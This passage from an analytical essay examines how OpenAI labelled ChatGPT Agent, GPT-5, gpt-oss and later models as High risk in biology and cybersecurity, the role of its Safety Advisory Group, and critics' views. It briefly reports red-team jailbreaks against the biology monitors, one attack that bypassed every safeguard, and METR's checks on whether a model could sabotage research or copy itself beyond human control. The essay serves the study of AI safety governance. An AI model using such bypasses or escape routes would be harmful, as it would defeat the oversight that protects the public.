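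OpenAI correctly placed the study among its safeguard tests and described it as "some additional reassurance". Elsewhere in the card, it relied on the study more heavily. It rated the risk that users might collect harmful information piece by piece as low because novices had been "unable to gain significant uplift". But a one-hour quiz cannot show what someone might collect over weeks, and the study could only rule out a large benefit.

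### "We have decided"

In the introduction to the card, OpenAI wrote "We have decided to treat this launch as High capability" without mentioning SAG, and it repeated the sentence at the start of the biology results. SAG appears only later, in the section on safeguards, where OpenAI says it acted "in accord with the SAG recommendation" and reports SAG's finding that the safeguards were sufficient. Neither OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), nor its short web page presenting the card mentions SAG.

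The phrase "We have decided" is accurate, because Leadership makes the decision and SAG only advises. But in April, OpenAI had reported that SAG determined o3 and o4-mini to be below High. In July, it reported what SAG recommended for Agent, but not whether SAG's members thought Agent had probably crossed the High threshold, thought it probably had not, or disagreed with one another.

The card also describes the threshold loosely. OpenAI's framework defines High as help that enables novices to create known threats, compared with what they could do with the tools of 2021. The card describes it as meaningful help for a novice "to create severe biological harm" and doesn't mention the 2021 baseline. Creating a threat is easier than causing severe harm with it, so OpenAI could have fairly good evidence that the model helps novices create threats without definitive evidence that it helps them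 cause severe harm.

Some press coverage conveyed less uncertainty than OpenAI had. In *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*, Nolan (2025) wrote in Fortune that the High classification "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices. This is the framework's definition of High, but OpenAI had not found that Agent could provide such assistance. The article later calls the decision precautionary and reports that OpenAI had no definitive evidence.

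### Praise and objections

Nolan also quotes two OpenAI employees who defended the decision. Boaz Barak, a member of the technical staff, said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release Agent without such safeguards, even though the company could not be sure that the model would enable a novice. He argued that a lack of knowledge and laboratory skill holds back biological attacks more than a lack of materials does, and that Agent without safeguards could narrow the knowledge gap. Keren Gu, a safety researcher, likewise said that OpenAI had activated the safeguards without definitive evidence. Barak's argument is a good reason to take precautions whether or not Agent had crossed the threshold.

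The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, praised the decision for the same reason. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Teran wrote that classifying the model as High without definitive evidence was the kind of precaution new technologies need. But Teran said the real test would come in practice, and asked how well the safeguards would resist jailbreaks, how OpenAI would vet researchers who wanted fuller access, and how fast it could stop someone with bad intentions.

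Stein-Perlman agreed that Agent might be dangerous, but objected in *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* that its scores were close to o3's and that OpenAI had never ruled out the same danger in o3. If he is right, OpenAI's July decision to treat Agent as High came late. OpenAI's cumulative argument partly supports his point, because it describes the earlier models as almost High and the latest gain as small.

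He also pointed out that OpenAI's safeguards were now "load-bearing", meaning that for the first time the company's case for safety depended on them rather than on the model's lack of dangerous abilities. He found the training and the monitor moderately robust, but doubted that they would stop a persistent attacker or that bans would keep one out. OpenAI says in the card that it has measures against banned users who return, but it published no evidence of how well they work. Stein-Perlman rated the company's work on Agent as similar in quality to that of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and better than that of any other AI company.

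His objection about security is harder to answer from the card. Under the framework, a High model needs strong protection against theft as well as misuse, because a thief who copied the model could run it without OpenAI's monitor or bans. OpenAI described its security in general terms, mentioning access controls and teams that watch for intruders and disloyal staff. It wrote that it had implemented the safeguards associated with High, but did not explicitly say that its security met the High standard. On 27 August, about a month after his first post, Stein-Perlman reported in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025) that OpenAI seemed to believe it met the standard but still had not said so, or named the kinds of attackers it could keep out. He guessed that OpenAI's security was slightly above level 2 on a scale that runs to 5, and thought that models like Agent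 needed level 3.

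## GPT-5 and later models: the same label for a different reason

On 7 August 2025, three weeks after ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI released GPT-5 and again treated a model as High in biology without finding that it had crossed the threshold. The introduction to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) repeats July's explanation that the company had no definitive evidence and chose to be cautious. The later biology section gives a different main reason. OpenAI writes there that the model "remains on the cusp" of High, and that the company is applying the label "primarily to ensure organizational readiness for future updates", which might make the model more capable.

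In July, OpenAI's cumulative argument was that Agent itself might already be over the High threshold. The later reason, organizational readiness, concerns versions that did not exist yet, so a company could give it for a model it was fairly sure was below High. Someone who read only the introduction would have missed this change.

GPT-5 is a family of models. A router sends each question either to a fast model, gpt-5-main, or to a reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, and there are smaller versions of both. The High label covers gpt-5-thinking, including gpt-5-thinking-pro, a setting that uses more computing power on each answer by working in parallel. The biology monitors cover those two and gpt-5-thinking-mini, although OpenAI does not explicitly call the mini model High. OpenAI mentions neither the label nor the monitors for gpt-5-main or for the smallest reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking-nano.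 In cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, the whole family stayed below High.

### No stronger than o3 in biology

OpenAI added a biology test called TroubleshootingBench. OpenAI's earlier protocol questions came from published procedures, which a model may have seen in training or can look up. For the new test, scientists with PhDs wrote out 52 procedures they had used in their own laboratories, changing several steps of any that came from a publication. They then wrote three questions about each procedure, each describing a realistic mistake and the failed result. Twelve other experts answered the questions, and OpenAI used their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as the indicative threshold. Among the models, gpt-5-thinking scored highest, one percentage point ahead of o3, a difference of one or two questions out of 156.

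On the older tests, gpt-5-thinking did not score highest. OpenAI's o3 still had the highest score on tacit knowledge, and ChatGPT Agent had the highest on the protocol questions, with every model below the median expert.

SecureBio, which had also tested Agent, ran five sets of questions ten times each. The human experts answered subsets that SecureBio had matched to each of them.

| Question set | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | Human experts |
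|---|---|---|---|
| Virology, full test | 41.4% | 42.0% | 22.6% |
| Virology, text only | 46.0% | 44.8% | – |
| Human pathogens | 53.7% | 58.3% | 30.8% |
| Molecular biology | 48.0% | 49.2% | 32.4% |
| Hardest biology set | 47.6% | 44.1% | – |

Averaged over the five sets, o3 scored less than half a point higher than GPT-5. SecureBio also gave helpful-only versions of both models four longer tasks. GPT-5's version was slightly weaker on two, slightly stronger on one and nearly identical on the last. Staff who questioned the models by hand found them broadly similar. They had been more impressed by Agent, which they thought had some new capabilities, so the evidence for treating GPT-5 as High was weaker than it had been for Agent in July.

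The helpful-only results may be a little low. On human pathogens, the helpful-only version of gpt-5-thinking scored 42.9%, almost 11 points below the ordinary version, and o3's score dropped by a similar amount. Refusals were rare on these questions, so removing them could not have raised the scores much, but the extra training may have slightly reduced both models' ability. That would affect the comparison with the High threshold more than the comparison between the two models.

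GPT-5's biology scores showed little of the progress it had made in other areas, such as software. METR estimated that gpt-5-thinking could complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person about two and a quarter hours, up from an hour and a half for o3.

### Similar ability, different classification

In April, SAG had found o3 below High. In August, it recommended treating GPT-5 as High, although the two models had about the same measured ability in biology. The test scores therefore cannot explain why the models were classified differently. OpenAI did not revise o3's rating to match. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, a paper that OpenAI published in the same week as GPT-5, still describes o3 as below High in biology.

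The strongest argument for the August decision is that a classification determines which safeguards OpenAI must use, and a company should have safeguards in place before it needs them. OpenAI expected to update gpt-5-thinking. If a model just below the threshold has no safeguards, a modest update could push it over the threshold while millions of people are using it. OpenAI also regards its test results as a lower bound, so acting early adds some of the margin that Stein-Perlman had found missing from the framework. The decision required fairly little extra work because the company had already built most of the protections for Agent, and it had been predicting this step since June.

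A remark by METR also supports treating a model as High early. METR spent three weeks checking whether gpt-5-thinking could greatly speed up AI research, sabotage it, or copy itself and operate outside human control. It judged all three unlikely, and expected that to remain true after another improvement as large as the one from o3. But it noted that if it had found a serious risk, the best time to respond would already have passed when it got access. These risks can arise before release, when a company uses a model internally or someone steals it. METR therefore wants developers to assess them before or during training, with a margin for further progress. It was discussing autonomy, but a stolen model could also be dangerous in biology. Treating a model as High early provides a margin for later versions, but a decision announced on release day does not reduce the risk from the months of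 internal use before it.

One objection to the decision is that the readiness argument applied equally in April, when OpenAI was already working on o3's successors. OpenAI has not published a rule for when readiness warrants a High label, so outsiders cannot predict when it will use this reason again or stop using it.

The decision also made the label less informative. After August, "High" could mean that a model had crossed the threshold, that OpenAI could not tell, or that the model was probably below it and the company was preparing for the next model. If a later version crossed the threshold, its public classification would stay the same. Once the safeguards are on, SAG also has less reason to determine whether a model has crossed the threshold, though the answer affects how much harm would follow if the safeguards failed.

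The objections are better arguments for treating o3 in April as OpenAI later treated GPT-5, or for giving precautionary decisions their own label. They do not show that OpenAI should have released GPT-5 without the safeguards. OpenAI had already put an early form of the biology safeguards on o3, so the two models differed less in practice than in their official ratings.

### What SAG did and what OpenAI reused

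As in July, OpenAI mentions SAG only in the section on safeguards. It writes that it acted in line with SAG's recommendation to treat gpt-5-thinking as High, and that SAG used the internal Safeguards Report to find that the protections "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It does not say whether organizational readiness was SAG's own reason for the recommendation.

OpenAI based much of its case for those safeguards on its earlier work on ChatGPT Agent. It kept the threat model, the categories of dangerous content and the two-stage monitor. Because the monitor ran on the same models, OpenAI did not test those models separately again and reprinted the July results. It also cited the novice study again, although the participants had used Agent and not GPT-5.

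Other evidence was new. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to give safe, general answers to questions with both peaceful and dangerous uses, whereas earlier models either helped fully or refused. With this training alone, gpt-5-thinking gave safe answers to 92.1% of the difficult prompts from specialists, compared with 82.9% for o3.

GPT-5 was also the first High-treated model that OpenAI offered through its API, the service that lets other companies build products on its models. With the API, unlike with ChatGPT, OpenAI may be unable to tell whether a dangerous request comes from a developer or one of their customers. OpenAI introduced a way for developers to mark which user sent each request, and said that after repeated dangerous requests it might withdraw access from developers who declined to use it. Nineteen testers with biology PhDs then spent about 380 hours attacking the API version. They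 reported 46 possible jailbreaks, three of which produced specific information that OpenAI thought would be useful to an attacker. OpenAI said its monitor would have blocked all three.

UK AISI found one attack that got past every layer of safeguards, and OpenAI was still patching the vulnerability when it published the system card. The company argued that a real attacker would eventually have been banned, but it knew of the attack when it announced SAG's finding that the safeguards were sufficient.

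### The open-weight models: a finding without safeguards

Days before GPT-5, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that anyone can download, run and retrain. OpenAI cannot monitor or ban people who run a model on their own computers, so the main safeguards for GPT-5 would not work for gpt-oss.

OpenAI confirmed that the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, scored below its indicative thresholds for High in all three Tracked Categories. It then retrained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as an attacker might. SAG reviewed this work and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in either area. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that the retrained model did worse than o3 and might have been slightly better at biology than other open-weight models.

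SAG also had outside advice on the method from METR (2025), which reviewed how OpenAI had done the retraining and testing. METR made 17 recommendations, which went to OpenAI's researchers and to SAG. OpenAI limited the review to recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk and better ways of measuring or drawing out dangerous capabilities, and that it could carry out within 14 business days.

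For gpt-oss, SAG made a finding about capability, whereas for GPT-5 it had only recommended a precaution. Part of the reason may be that treating GPT-5 as High meant running monitors that already existed, while treating gpt-oss as High would probably have meant keeping its weights private. OpenAI does not say that this influenced SAG, and the retraining gave the group better evidence of worst-case ability than an ordinary test would have. But the comparison with o3 was reassuring largely because OpenAI counted o3 as below High. Within days, the company was treating another model, about as capable as o3, as High, so it matters more how far below o3 the retrained model was.

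### The label after August 2025

OpenAI later applied the High label to more of its models, including fast ones for everyday use. It described GPT-5.5 Instant as the first Instant model it was treating as High in biology and cybersecurity. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI said it was "treating" all three GPT-5.6 models as High in both categories, and it used the same wording in August for an update that gave free users a new default model.

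In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) used stronger language in its summary, where the company "determined" that Astra reaches High in biology. The detailed section is more cautious. It concludes that OpenAI should treat the model as High as a precaution, and adds that further laboratory studies with human participants might change this. The test scores did not settle the question:

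| Test | Indicative threshold | GPT-6 Astra | With refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Protocol questions | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct to get an upper estimate, and on that basis Astra passed three of the four thresholds. Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributed the very large jumps in some scores mostly to safety training, not to greater ability. Astra passed the tacit-knowledge threshold only because refusals counted as correct, and OpenAI was considering retiring that test and TroubleshootingBench because they may have become too easy for its models. The newest card, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dates from 17 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2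 Astra and Sol*, quotes its summary, in which OpenAI "determined" that both new models meet the High threshold in biology. The GPT-6 summary had also sounded like a finding, so this wording alone does not show that OpenAI had made one. The evidence did not become clearly stronger either. Mowshowitz notes that scores on the High-level biology tests fell slightly, and SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes and no distinct step up. SAG has also become less visible. In the GPT-6 card's opening summary and its explanation of the biology and cybersecurity ratings, OpenAI writes "we" and does not mention the group, although SAG's formal role under version 2 had not changed.

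OpenAI also began with a precaution in cybersecurity. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, became the first that OpenAI treated as High in that area, again without definitive evidence that it had crossed the threshold. Later that year, OpenAI similarly announced that it could not rule out capabilities at the next level, Critical, in its upcoming model, Astra. By the time it released Astra, OpenAI had found that the model met the Critical threshold. Cybersecurity is easier to test directly than biology because a model can attack real software in isolation without hurting anyone. In one such test, Astra found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities. OpenAI cannot safely run an equivalent test in biology, so it has to rely on written questions and harmless laboratory work.
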